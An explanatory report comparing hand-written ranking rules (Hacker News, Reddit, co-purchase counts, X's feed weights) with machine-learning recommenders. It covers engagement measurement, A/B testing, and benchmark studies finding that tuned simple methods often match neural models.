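# Simple Algorithms and Machine-Learning Recommenders: Engagement, User Outcomes and When Complexity Pays

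## What separates a simple ranking rule from a machine-learning recommender?

A recommender is a system that chooses which items a person sees on an online service, and in what order. Recommenders fill the home pages of streaming services, the feeds of social networks, the front pages of link-sharing sites and the "you may also like" strips of online shops. Services use them because their catalogues hold far more items than a person has the time or patience to look through. Instagram's Explore page selects from billions of posts, according to Meta (2023). Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, estimated that a typical Netflix member loses interest after looking at 10 to 20 titles over 60 to 90 seconds.

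People write a simple ranking rule, or heuristic, by hand, with few or no numbers fitted to data. A machine-learning recommender has thousands to billions of internal numbers, called parameters, that a computer fits to records of what people clicked, watched or bought. Most large services now combine the two, and the boundary between them is not sharp.

### The simple rules

The simplest rule puts the newest items first. Social networks use it for chronological feeds, which usually include only accounts the user follows. The rule needs no record of anyone's behaviour, and users can check that it works as described. But an account that posts thirty times a day crowds out one that posts weekly.

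Popularity ranking gives everyone the same list, with the most-used items first. It needs only a counter, but items at the top get seen more, so they collect more use and stay there. Many services therefore discount popularity by age.

The best-documented example is Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers where users vote stories up. *How Hacker News ranking algorithm works* (2015) takes the formula from the published code and simplifies it to:

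score = (points − 1) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. Adding 2 to the age keeps a brand-new story from having a near-zero divisor and an enormous score. The exponent, 1.8, is called gravity and sets how fast a story sinks. A 10-hour-old story with 101 points scores 100 / 12^1.8, or about 1.14. A 2-hour-old story with 21 points scores 20 / 4^1.8, or about 1.65, so it ranks higher with a fifth of the votes. If neither gets another vote for ten hours, the order reverses (0.38 for the older story against 0.17 for the newer), because a story loses a larger share of its score each hour when it is new.

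A programmer picked the gravity of 1.8 rather than fitting it to data, and that choice determines which of the two stories readers see first. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) documents an older version of the code that used a gravity of 1.4, under which the 10-hour-old story ranks first, by 3.08 to 2.87.

The live site's ranking is also more complex than its formula. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, collected the top 60 stories every minute for several days and compared their positions with the scores the formula predicted. The formula mostly held, in a version that raises the vote count to the power 0.8, so each additional vote counts for less. But about 20% of front-page stories had a penalty that lowered their rank. Some penalties depended on the website a story came from. Another applied once a story had at least 40 comments and more comments than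 votes, a sign of an argument. One story fell from 5th place to 22nd when it got its 40th comment. Simple rules often gather exceptions like these in use, while the core formula stays short.

Other sites discount age differently. Lobsters, a smaller site of the same kind, counts votes on a logarithmic scale and gives each story a starting value that rises steadily with its submission time (Raykar, 2026). Reddit's classic rule is similar. Herman, who runs the small blogging service Bear, calculated that a Reddit post needs ten times the points to outrank one that is 12.5 hours younger. Under such a rule, time alone never changes the order of two posts, so a site can store each score and recompute it only when someone votes. Hacker News has to keep refreshing its scores. At the time of Shirriff's study, it re-ranked one randomly chosen story from the top 50 every 30 seconds. Much of the appeal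 of simple rules is that they are easy to run, and Herman wanted one for Bear that could run as a single database query.

All vote-based rules depend on early luck, because a story that few people see in its first hour rarely recovers. Quality News' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* describes a story that received 6 upvotes over its first two submissions and 437 on its third.

The last of the classic rules is "people who chose this also chose", which Amazon made familiar. The system counts how often the same people chose each pair of items, then corrects for how popular each item is. For example, 40% of people who buy a tent might also buy a phone charger, and 30% might also buy a sleeping bag. If 40% of all customers buy a charger, tent buyers are no more likely than average to buy one. If only 3% of all customers buy a sleeping bag, tent buyers are ten times as likely as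 average to buy one, so the sleeping bag should come first. This rule is the simplest of the nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend items similar to those a user chose, or items that similar users chose. It falls between the two kinds of recommender, because its counts come from recorded behaviour but a person wrote the rule that turns them into a list.

### A learned recommender, step by step

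Large services narrow the pool of items in stages, because running one model over billions of items for each visit would take too long. The system Meta described for Instagram Explore is typical.

The first step is to gather candidates. Several sources each pick out posts that the user might like, cutting billions of posts down to thousands. Some sources are simple rules, such as choosing trending posts or posts popular in the user's area. Another is a "two-tower" model, which is a pair of neural networks. One turns facts about the user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a post. Training pulls the two lists close together when the user engaged with the post, so the system can later find candidates by looking for posts whose numbers are close to the user's. Because the networks run separately, Meta can compute the posts' numbers in advance, but the model cannot use facts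 about the user and post as a pair, such as how often this user has liked this author's posts. These facts are usually the most informative.

In the next stage, prediction, a light model cuts the thousands of candidates to about 100. A much heavier model then estimates how likely the user is to click each remaining item, like it, ask to see less of it, and so on. Meta can retrain these networks every hour on new user behaviour.

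The third step combines the predictions into one score with a weighted sum. Meta multiplies the predicted chance of a click by one weight and the predicted chance of a like by another, adds the results, and subtracts the predicted chance that the user will ask to see less of such posts, multiplied by a third weight. Other predicted actions enter the sum in the same way. The model does not learn these weights along with the probabilities. Meta has hundreds of such adjustable settings, which engineers tune through experiments on live users. The engineers choose one measure to raise and limits on how far others may fall, then let software search for good values, sometimes for more than a month.

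The social network X published the weights for its "For You" feed in August 2026, Slashdot reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are rare, and a tiny probability needs a large weight to affect the ranking.

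Changing one of these weights can change which post ranks first, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply from a viewer, and gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Both have a 0.1% chance of a copied link and a 0.01% chance of a report. With X's August weights, A scores about 0.097 and B about 0.167, so B ranks first. If the reply weight were 1 instead of 5, A would score 0.057 and B 0.047, so A would rank first. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the reply weight determines whether the feed favors the post more likely to be liked or the one more likely to draw replies.

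X often changes these weights. Mick's early December 2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which tracks each release of the code, put the weight of a like at 0.708 and recorded four changes to the weight of "not interested" since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. In 2023, when X was still Twitter, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* noted that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. By August 2026, a reply was worth 10 likes. The models behind the predictions also changed, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable, but X has clearly lowered the value of a reply relative to a like. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* observes that platforms in general adjust such weights frequently.

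The last step adjusts the ranking. X multiplies the score of an author's second post in the feed by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, down to a floor of 0.25 for later posts. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. If post B above were its author's third in the feed, its score would drop to about 0.073 and A would rank above it. X also lifts one little-seen post by a small account towards the 15th or 16th place in the feed to address the cold-start problem, the difficulty of placing a new user or item with little or no recorded behaviour. Filters then remove deleted posts, spam and violent material.

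X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from this system. That is accurate for the prediction step, where a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares. But the weights, discounts and filters around it are still rules that people wrote.

### How the prediction works

The classic method for predicting taste is matrix factorisation. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every film, where a cell holds the user's rating and nearly all the cells are empty. The method describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. With two numbers each, it might look like this:

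| | Space thriller (2.2, 0.1) | Romantic comedy (0.2, 2.1) | Film neither has seen (1.5, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1.8, 0.4) | 4.00 | 1.20 | 3.26 |
| Ben (0.3, 1.9) | 0.85 | 4.05 | 3.11 |

Ana's score for the thriller is 1.8 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 4.00. The first number seems to stand for something like a taste for space and the second for romance, but nobody assigned those meanings, which come from the fitting. The last column is the useful one because the model can fill an empty cell there by combining the film's numbers, which come from other people's ratings, with Ana's numbers, which come from her ratings of other films.

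The training program fits the numbers by correcting errors. Suppose a third user, Carla, starts at (1, 0.5) and a film at (2, 1), so the prediction is 2.5, but Carla gave the film 4. The error is 1.5. The program adds to each list a small multiple of the other, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, Carla moves to (1.30, 0.65) and the film to (2.15, 1.075), and the new prediction is 3.49. The program repeats this over every known rating, many times. People still have to choose the step size, how many numbers each user and film gets, and how strongly to hold the numbers near zero so that a handful of ratings does not produce an extreme profile. Engineers call this tuning, and a badly tuned model can perform much worse than the same model tuned well.

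*Recommender Systems and Collaborative Filtering* (2019), a statistician's notebook, remarks that undergraduates whose training ends at linear regression can follow the technique. A learned model also doesn't have to be trained step by step. EASE, a linear model that scores items directly from a user's past choices, gets all its weights from a single matrix calculation.

Matrix factorisation ignores the order of a user's actions. It treats someone who bought a cot three years ago and a school bag yesterday the same as someone who bought them in the opposite order. Sequence models take the user's actions in order and predict the next one. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027) describe the main types in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*. GRU4Rec processes the history one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Caser slides small pattern detectors over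 the most recent items. SASRec uses self-attention, the mechanism inside transformers, to weigh every past action by its relevance to the next. All three store a separate list of numbers for each item, so the model grows with the catalogue, and the list for a new item with no history contains nothing useful.

Generative recommenders address that weakness. They produce the next item's identifier token by token, as a language model produces words. In TIGER, the design that popularised the approach, each item gets a "Semantic ID", a short series of codes derived from its description, so similar items share their first codes. Three codes with 256 possible values each can label about 16.8 million items using only 768 tokens. What the model learns about hiking boots then also applies to a pair that nobody has bought yet. Later systems such as OneRec replace the funnel of separate stages with one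 such model, and the newest generate written reasoning about the user before they generate the item.

### Three differences inside "simple versus AI"

A comparison between "a simple algorithm" and "AI" usually mixes three separate differences. The first is personalisation, which means showing different people different items according to what is known about each. The second is learning, that is, whether a computer fitted the method to recorded behaviour. The third is the size of the model. They often arrive together, but they need not:

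| Method | Different list for each person? | Fitted to behaviour? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News formula | No | No | A few constants |
| Chronological feed | Yes, through the accounts each user follows | No | None |
| Netflix's lists of similar titles | No | Yes | One stored list per title |
| Matrix factorisation | Yes | Yes | A short list of numbers per user and item |
| X's "For You" feed | Yes | Yes | A large transformer |

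People tend to forget the middle row. Netflix computes a ranked list of similar titles for every title in its catalogue. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe that list as unpersonalised because it is the same for every member. Personalisation enters only when the system decides which lists to put on a member's page and which titles from them to show. Netflix's main personalised ranking also worked better with what Gomez-Uribe and Hunt call a "pretty healthy dose" of unpersonalised popularity.

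If a shop replaces its bestseller list with a large neural network and sales rise by 5%, personalisation, learning and model size have all changed at once, and a small matrix factorisation model might have produced the same rise. If a service replaces that small model with a transformer, mostly the size changes. Switching a social feed from ranked to chronological removes the learning but keeps the user's own choice of accounts. It often also removes posts from strangers, which changes the candidates rather than the ranking. From here on, this report therefore classifies each study on all three differences.

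### Measuring the gain

Most comparisons count engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, plays, time spent and days active. Each of these measures biases the result. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt point out that counting hours gives too much credit to long television series, where one good suggestion can fill several weeks, while counting distinct titles probably overcorrects in favour of films. Some measures are ambiguous. A shorter wait before the first play could mean better suggestions, or that people settled too quickly. For a subscription service, the measure closest to revenue is retention, the share of members who keep paying.

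The easiest test to run is offline evaluation, which applies a method to recorded behaviour without showing its choices to anyone. The tester hides each user's latest action, uses the method to rank items and checks where the hidden item landed. On Amazon video-game reviews, for instance, Zhu and colleagues raised Recall@5 to 0.0847, from 0.0710 for the strongest baseline (comparison method). In their set-up, this means the item the user chose next was among the top five suggestions about 8.5% of the time, up from 7.1%, a relative improvement of 19%.

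Offline evaluation assumes that people would have done the same things had they seen different suggestions, a flaw that more data cannot fix. People mostly click on what the old system showed them, so a new method with very different suggestions scores badly even if users would have liked them. Netflix relied on such tests to decide what to try next, though Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found them less predictive of live results than they wanted.

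An A/B test avoids the problem by randomly assigning real users to groups, giving each group a different version and comparing what they do. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from the version, so a difference too large to be chance comes from the version. The usual summary is the lift, the percentage change relative to the comparison group. If the comparison group watches 50 minutes a day and the other group watches 51, the lift is 2%. Detecting small lifts requires very large groups. If half of its members stayed on, Netflix would need roughly 2 million people per group to detect a 0.1 percentage point difference in retention.

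Netflix ran its tests for two to six months and preferred to run them on new members, because existing members react to the change itself. Different suggestions show them titles they had overlooked, so they watch more for a while even if the new method is no better. Short tests on existing members can therefore make a new recommender look better than it is.

A/B tests also measure one change at a time, and adding up their lifts can mislead. If a service makes ten changes in a year and each shows a 0.5% lift in its own test, the total may well be less than 5%, because some changes have overlapping effects, some gains fade, and some of the measured lifts were due to chance. A holdback is an A/B test that measures the combined effect directly, by keeping one group on an old version while everyone else gets the improvements and then comparing the two groups. Meanwhile, the service misses out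 on the gains it would have had from the held-back group.

A recommender's measured lift depends on whether the test counts viewing from one row or across the whole service. Suppose a new model for one row of a home page raises viewing from that row from 10 minutes a day to 13, while viewing from the rest of the page falls from 40 minutes to 37. The row's lift is 30%, but total viewing stays at 50 minutes. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported several clear wins a year at Netflix, a larger number of changes that raised total viewing by too little to affect retention, and a still larger number that raised use of one part of the product without moving total viewing or retention. In some of this last group, the row had simply taken viewing from other rows, and in others any wider gain was too small for the test to detect. To measure effects on the whole service, Netflix kept each member on the same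 version for the entire test. Assigning versions afresh at every visit gives more precise statistics on a single row, but it cannot measure a change in total viewing or cancellations.

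## Do simple methods beat newer models on benchmark datasets?

Researchers test most new recommenders offline, on public datasets of old ratings, purchases and clicks, because A/B tests require a live service. On these benchmarks, simple methods often match or beat newer ones. Tuned nearest-neighbour methods and linear models have outscored many neural recommenders since 2017, and in 2026 two research teams did the same using rules that mostly count which items follow which others. Neural models still clearly outperform simple methods on some datasets, including MovieLens-20M, which contains 20 million film ratings.

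The simple methods that win give each person a different list, as do the newer models they compete with. These methods differ in how they learn from behaviour and in how large they are. Popularity ranking, which gives everyone the same list, comes last by a wide margin in the comparisons below that include it.

### How the test produces a score

The standard offline test hides each user's last action and scores a method by where it ranks the hidden item. Testers usually also set aside the next-to-last action for choosing the method's settings, so that the last action plays no part in the tuning.

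Two scores dominate. Recall@10 is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the top ten. NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards a high position. A hidden item at position r earns 1 / log₂(r + 1), which is 1 at the top of the list, 0.63 in second place, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. Below tenth it earns nothing. The score is the average over users. Here are two invented methods and four users:

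| | Positions of the four hidden items | Recall@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1, 3, 10, 40 | 0.75 | 0.447 |
| Method B | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 0.310 |

Method B scores higher on recall but lower on NDCG, so which method a paper reports as better can depend on the score it uses. When the tester hides several items per user, NDCG divides the total by the best possible total. If a user's two hidden items are ranked first and third, the NDCG is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.92.

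### Tuned older methods against neural models

*Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) traces doubts about neural recommenders to 2017, when a nearest-neighbour method matched the first version of GRU4Rec. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to rerun 18 neural methods from leading conferences. They succeeded with seven, and older methods beat six of those. An extended study in 2021 found that 11 of 12 neural models did no better than tuned baselines.

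Neural Collaborative Filtering was the best-known of the newer models that did worse than simple methods. It replaces the multiply-and-add step of matrix factorisation with a neural network that learns how to combine the user's numbers with the item's. Rendle and colleagues (2020) found that, with proper tuning, the multiply-and-add step did better.

Much of the apparent advantage of newer models comes from researchers spending weeks on their own model and often running older ones on default settings. Many researchers also represent each user and item with the same number of values in every method, typically 64 or 128, and call this a fair comparison. Rendle and colleagues showed in 2022 that a matrix factorisation method from 2008 could compete with much newer models when it used thousands of values. Some baselines are also poor copies of the original method. Hidasi and Czapp (2023) examined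 six reimplementations of GRU4Rec by other programmers and found that many left out features of the original, which can greatly lower the scores. In 37% of the papers that Sun and colleagues surveyed in 2020, researchers tuned settings directly on the test data, which inflates the scores.

Neural models win some fair comparisons. In 2023, Anelli and colleagues compared older methods with graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between users and items. Some graph networks won on some datasets, and the best graph network was often one of the simplest. Later studies have mostly favoured traditional methods. Shehzad and Jannach found in 2024 that recent graph networks for predicting the next click in a visit often did worse than tuned nearest-neighbour methods. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach reported in 2025 that five "intent-aware" models, which try to infer what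 a user currently wants, each lost to at least one traditional method.

### EASE, a strong simple method

EASE had the best average result in a 2022 comparison of a dozen methods on three fairly small datasets. It is a learned recommender, but it has no hidden layers and only one setting to tune. Steck introduced it in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data* (2019) while working at Netflix.

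The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if the user chose the item and 0 otherwise. EASE computes a second table, B, with a row and a column for every item. B_ij is how much choosing item i adds to the score of item j. A user's score for item j is the sum of these amounts over all the items the user has chosen.

The best B is the one whose scores come closest to reproducing X. In symbols, EASE minimises

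‖X − XB‖² + λ‖B‖², with B_jj = 0 for every item j.

The first term adds up the squared errors over all users and items. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The condition B_jj = 0 stops an item from predicting itself. Otherwise, the model could reproduce X perfectly by giving each item a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other item, without learning how items relate.

This problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero, with one extra unknown γ_j per item to enforce the condition, gives

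(X'X + λI) B = X'X − diag(γ).

Here X' is X with its rows and columns swapped, I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and diag(γ) has the unknowns on its diagonal. Let P be the inverse of (X'X + λI). Multiplying both sides by P and rearranging gives B = I − P diag(λ + γ). On the diagonal this reads B_jj = 1 − P_jj (λ + γ_j), and since B_jj has to be 0, λ + γ_j must equal 1 / P_jj. The unknowns drop out and leave

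B_ij = −P_ij / P_jj when i and j differ, and B_jj = 0.

Steck's program for EASE has five lines of Python. Its only input besides λ is X'X, a table showing how many users chose both items in each pair, with each item's total on the diagonal. "People who chose this also chose" recommendations use the same counts, and EASE adds a matrix inversion.

An invented camera shop illustrates the inversion. It sells tripods, Canon lenses and Nikon lenses, each bought by 90 customers. Fifty customers bought a tripod and a Canon lens, 50 bought a tripod and a Nikon lens, and 10 bought both lenses. With λ = 10, the diagonal entries become 100. Inverting the table and dividing gives two weights for predicting a Canon lens: +0.6 from a tripod and −0.2 from a Nikon lens. A customer who has bought only a tripod scores 0.6 for the Canon lens, and one who has also bought a Nikon lens scores 0.4. A rule that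 only counted shared buyers would slightly raise a Nikon owner's score for the Canon lens, because 10 people bought both. EASE lowers the score, because so many buyers of each lens also own a tripod that one would expect well over 10 people to own both lenses.

These negative weights matter in practice. In Steck's tests, about 60% of the weights were negative, and setting them to zero lowered NDCG@100 on the Netflix data from 0.393 to 0.373. The full results, again in NDCG@100, were:

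| Dataset | Popularity ranking | Matrix factorisation | Best neural model | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-20M | 0.191 | 0.386 | 0.426 | 0.420 |
| Netflix Prize ratings | 0.159 | 0.351 | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| Million Song Dataset | 0.058 | 0.257 | 0.316 | 0.389 |

Steck took the scores for matrix factorisation and the neural models from the paper that introduced the best neural model. Its authors had every reason to tune their own model well but less reason to tune matrix factorisation, so the matrix factorisation scores may be too low. EASE beat the best neural model by 23% on the song data and by 2% on the Netflix data, but lost to it by 1% on MovieLens-20M.

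Training EASE took under two minutes on the Netflix data and under 20 on the songs, on a rented machine with 16 processors. Tuning the most similar earlier model had taken about two weeks on the Netflix data. Although its arithmetic is simple, EASE needs a lot of memory, because B has as many entries as the number of items squared, about 1.7 billion for 41,140 songs. Benigni and colleagues could not run it on a dataset of Amazon book ratings because it needed more than the 64 GB their server had. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes some later variants that avoid this problem by approximating the inverse and keeping only part of B. Researchers still use the original as a starting point, for instance in *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (2026).

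### Diffusion recommenders

The most thorough recent test of whether things have improved concerns diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators. They learn to remove noise from data a little at a time. DiffRec, published in 2023 at SIGIR, a leading conference, treats a user's record of choices as a noisy version of their real tastes and trains a network to clean it up. Three more diffusion recommenders followed at SIGIR in 2024, each with results that appeared to advance the field.

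Benigni and colleagues reran all four models ten times per configuration, using the original code and data and the settings reported in the papers. They also ran 18 baselines under the same conditions, trying up to 50 combinations of settings for each. Including tuning runs, they trained 10,282 models, which took 1.87 years of computing time. The four models and the baselines all personalise, and nearly all of them learn from behaviour, so the comparison mainly tests whether a larger, more elaborate model helps.

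For each of the four models, at least one baseline did as well or better. On the Amazon book ratings, a nearest-neighbour method from 2001 reached an NDCG@10 of 0.0743, while the best of four DiffRec variants reached 0.0566 and the basic version 0.0450. Popularity ranking scored 0.0030. Two older matrix factorisation methods scored 0.0387 and 0.0275, below every version of DiffRec. The weaker of these was the only non-neural baseline in the original DiffRec paper, so the paper could report a win without testing the kind of method that beats DiffRec. The margins were smaller on the other datasets. DiffRec was level with the nearest-neighbour method on Yelp reviews, where several other older methods beat it, and EASE beat it on MovieLens-1M, a smaller set of film ratings.

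The published numbers were also hard to reproduce. The team fully or partly reproduced the results of 8 of DiffRec's 17 configurations. Another model's results varied by up to 18% between runs, which is more than many of the improvements that papers in this field report. All four original papers reported results from a single run.

Benigni and colleagues tuned the baselines but not the diffusion models, and they accept that other settings might improve DiffRec. They argue that whoever proposes a method has to show that it beats a strong baseline. That standard is reasonable, but it means the study refutes the four papers' evidence, not the idea of diffusion recommenders. The researchers also suspect that diffusion models are poorly matched to the offline test, because the models are good at producing many different plausible outputs, while the test rewards a single list that stays almost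 the same every time.

### Counting rules that rival Transformers

Tuning cannot explain the next result, because the winning method had no training at all. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*, wrote a rule that looks only at the last item a user chose, or the last two. It starts from a map of which item came straight after which in the training histories. From the user's last item, it collects the items that directly followed it in other people's histories, then the items that followed those, and so on for up to three steps. It then ranks them with a short formula:

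score = text similarity to the last item + 0.5 × (strength of the direct link, from 0 to 1)

The second part applies only to direct followers, and the item that followed most often has the strongest link. A direct follower with a similarity of 0.6 and a link strength of 0.8 scores 1.0, so it outranks an item two steps away with a similarity of 0.9. The team kept the same settings for every dataset.

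On four sets of Amazon reviews, the rule beat all seven learned recommenders tested, including SASRec and the generative recommender TIGER. It beat the best of them on NDCG@10 by 16% for beauty products, 17% for toys, 38% for sports goods and 44% for CDs. The absolute gains were small. For beauty products, the rule put the hidden item in the top ten for 7.9% of users, against 7.2% for the best learned model.

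The rule came first on five of 14 datasets and second on another five. Han and colleagues call it competitive on all ten, which overstates some of the second-place results. It was practically level with the winner on bookmarks from the site Delicious (0.0754 against 0.0757), but on children's books from Goodreads it scored 0.125 against 0.161. It ranked third or lower on the other four datasets, and on news articles from the MIND dataset it scored 0.055 against 0.139.

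The rule works where a dataset offers a shortcut, and the team identified three:

- **Few likely successors.** In the beauty data, an item had on average about 9 different direct followers, out of 12,101 products. In MovieLens-1M it had 79.
- **Successors that resemble each other.** Ranking toys purely by how similar their descriptions are to the last one bought gave an NDCG@10 of 0.050, above SASRec's 0.042. The same trick almost never worked for Yelp, where people do not go from one business to another with a similar description.
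- **Histories that hardly matter.** SASRec scored 0.0331 on the beauty data with full histories and 0.0333 when it could use only the last item. On MovieLens-1M and the news data, full histories helped a great deal.

Another way to check whether a dataset depends on sequence is to shuffle each user's history and see how much worse a sequence model does. *Does It Look Sequential?* (2024) applied this test to common datasets and treated an accuracy drop below 10% as a sign that the order carries little information.

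The rule is simpler than the models it beat, but it still relies heavily on machine learning. It measures text similarity with an encoder from Google's FLAN-T5, a large pretrained language model. The counts are the only information it uses about the behaviour of a shop's customers.

Petrov, Chandar and colleagues at Spotify (2026) went further and left out text. In *Do Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?*, they compared Transformers with two rules that only add up evidence from pairs of items. The rules are Sequential Rules, an existing method, and PCTM, a new one that works in three steps.

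PCTM first counts how often each item came after each other item in the training histories, and gives less weight to pairs that are further apart. On the beauty data, an item four places later counts half as much as the one straight after. It then converts the counts into probabilities. A single chance sighting should not produce a confident prediction, so every item gets a small imaginary count as well:

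probability of a after b = (count of a after b + τ / N) / (count of everything after b + τ)

N is the number of items in the catalogue, and τ sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh the imaginary counts. On the beauty data the best τ was 11,250, which gives each product roughly one imaginary count. In the last step, PCTM scores a candidate by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each item in the user's history points to it, with recent items weighing more. In a long history from the beauty data, the latest item gets 40% of the weight, the one before it 24% and the one before that 14%. A final term adjusts for overall popularity.

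The team ran both rules against SASRec, trained with an improved objective, and eSASRec, a 2025 refinement of it. The scores are NDCG@10 over the full catalogue:

| Dataset | SASRec | eSASRec | Sequential Rules | PCTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty | 0.0537 | 0.0524 | 0.0605 | 0.0635 |
| Amazon sports | 0.0315 | 0.0324 | 0.0371 | 0.0368 |
| Amazon toys | 0.0575 | 0.0533 | 0.0730 | 0.0738 |
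| MovieLens-1M | 0.1662 | 0.1739 | 0.1505 | 0.1815 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.1806 | 0.1969 | 0.1115 | 0.1431 |

The better rule beat eSASRec by 15 to 38% on the three Amazon datasets and by 4.4% on MovieLens-1M. On the toys dataset, the older SASRec was the stronger Transformer, and the better rule beat it by 28%. On MovieLens-20M, the better rule trailed eSASRec by 27.3%.

These rules add up separate evidence from each item, so they cannot represent what a combination of items means. Flour and yeast together suggest that someone will want a bread tin, even if neither does alone. A Transformer can learn this. If it still does no better than the rules on a dataset, the result is no evidence that such combinations matter there, and a higher score on that dataset does not show that a new model handles them well. Petrov and colleagues therefore conclude that improvements shown only on small Amazon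 datasets are weak evidence of better sequence modelling unless the new model also beats strong pair rules. Zhu and colleagues reported their 19% gain on video-game reviews from the same family of Amazon datasets. Among 94 papers on generative recommenders that Han and colleagues surveyed, 86.6% used Amazon reviews.

Results on MovieLens-20M show that Transformers can learn something the pair rules miss. But the order of the ratings may reflect the website more than the order in which people watched the films, because people enter ratings partly to teach the site their tastes, and often for films it has just shown them. Petrov and colleagues present their study as work in progress and have not yet tested data from a commercial service. Netflix, for one, reports that modern models do increase engagement on its service.

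The Spotify scores also cast doubt on part of the graph rule's lead. Han and colleagues ran the learned models with the settings from the models' original papers, without retuning them, a weakness that earlier critics had also found in papers promoting neural models. On the beauty data, SASRec scored 0.033 in their runs and 0.054 in Spotify's, while the graph rule scored 0.051. On sports goods, SASRec scored 0.018 in their runs and 0.032 in Spotify's, while the graph rule scored 0.029. The two teams' set-ups may differ in other ways, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but a better-trained SASRec might well have beaten the graph rule on two of the three Amazon datasets that both teams used. The pair rules do not have this problem because they were compared with the better-trained SASRec.

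A learned model with a lower average score can also do better for some users. Han and colleagues found little overlap between the users the graph rule got right and those the learned models got right. The rule did best when the hidden item was within a few steps of the last one on the map, while the learned models did better when it was more than three steps away. A service that wants less obvious suggestions could prefer the model with the lower average.

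### Faults in the test itself

Two other problems can distort the ranking even when researchers have tuned every method properly. One is the sampled metric. Ranking a full catalogue for every user takes time, so since at least 2008 some researchers have ranked the hidden item against a small random sample instead. This can reverse the order of two methods. Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items and method A always ranks the hidden item 300th. The item never appears in a list of ten, so the true Recall@10 is 0. But in a sample of 99 other items, only about three will rank above it, so the sampled Recall@10 is close to 1. Method B ranks the hidden item 5th for 30% of users and 5,000th for the rest, and it scores 0.30 in both tests. The sample therefore makes A look more than three times as good as B, although B is better on the full catalogue. Petrov and colleagues ranked the full catalogue,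 so their results do not have this fault.

The other problem is data leakage, which happens when information from the test period gets into the training data. Hiding each user's last action for testing causes it by default. If Ana last bought something in March and Ben in December, the training data include most of Ben's purchases from April onwards. The method then predicts Ana's March purchase using data on what sold that summer, which a live system would not have had in March.

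Training on everything before a single date and testing on what comes after prevents leakage. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison this way on six datasets, and the graph rule had the highest Recall@10 on five. On beauty products it reached 3.3%, against 2.5% for the best learned model. On MovieLens-1M it lost again, with 10.6% against 14.4%. So leakage does not explain why the rule beats the learned models on Amazon data.

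Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the 51 papers that RecSys, the field's main conference, accepted for its reproducibility track between 2020 and 2025. These papers mostly relied on the same few datasets, measures and ways of splitting the data as the work they were checking. Repeated findings that simple methods win may therefore rest on the same few datasets.

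### Recommenders built on large language models

Large language models outperformed conventional recommenders in RecBench, a benchmark presented in *Can LLMs Outshine Conventional Recommenders?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025). The paper tested up to 17 large models on five datasets from fashion, news, video, books and music. The language models improved AUC, the chance that a model scores a clicked item above an unclicked one, by up to 5% when predicting whether a user would click an item. They improved NDCG@10 by up to 170% when predicting the next item. All the methods personalise and learn from behaviour, so the main differences are the size of the model and what it learned from text before it saw any users.

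An improvement as large as 170% is a reason to check the baselines. *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (2025), the earlier version of the study, used fixed learning rates (the step sizes in training) and described no search for better settings. The conventional neural recommenders that the language models beat may therefore have performed well below their best. The paper also left out popularity ranking, nearest-neighbour methods and EASE, simple methods that have beaten such recommenders elsewhere. The training sets were small too, which probably favours language models because they have already learned about products and songs from their training text.

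The text itself may account for part of the gain. In tests by Han and colleagues on purchase data from the fashion chain H&M, the graph rule, which combines counts with text similarity, scored 0.087, against 0.062 for the best generative recommender and 0.037 for SASRec. If a similar rule did as well on RecBench's fashion data, a service could get much of the benefit of the text without running a language model for each visit. That would matter because Liu and colleagues found their language models too slow for real-time use.

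Such results are hard to check independently. Shehzad and Jannach (2026), in *Reproducibility of LLM-based Recommender Systems Research*, examined 64 papers from leading conferences. Nearly two thirds shared their code, but none gave every detail needed to reproduce its results. Of the 39 papers that trained a language model further on recommendation data, only six (about 15%) supplied everything needed to repeat that step. Other researchers therefore cannot rerun the experiments as published, though the reported gains may still be real.

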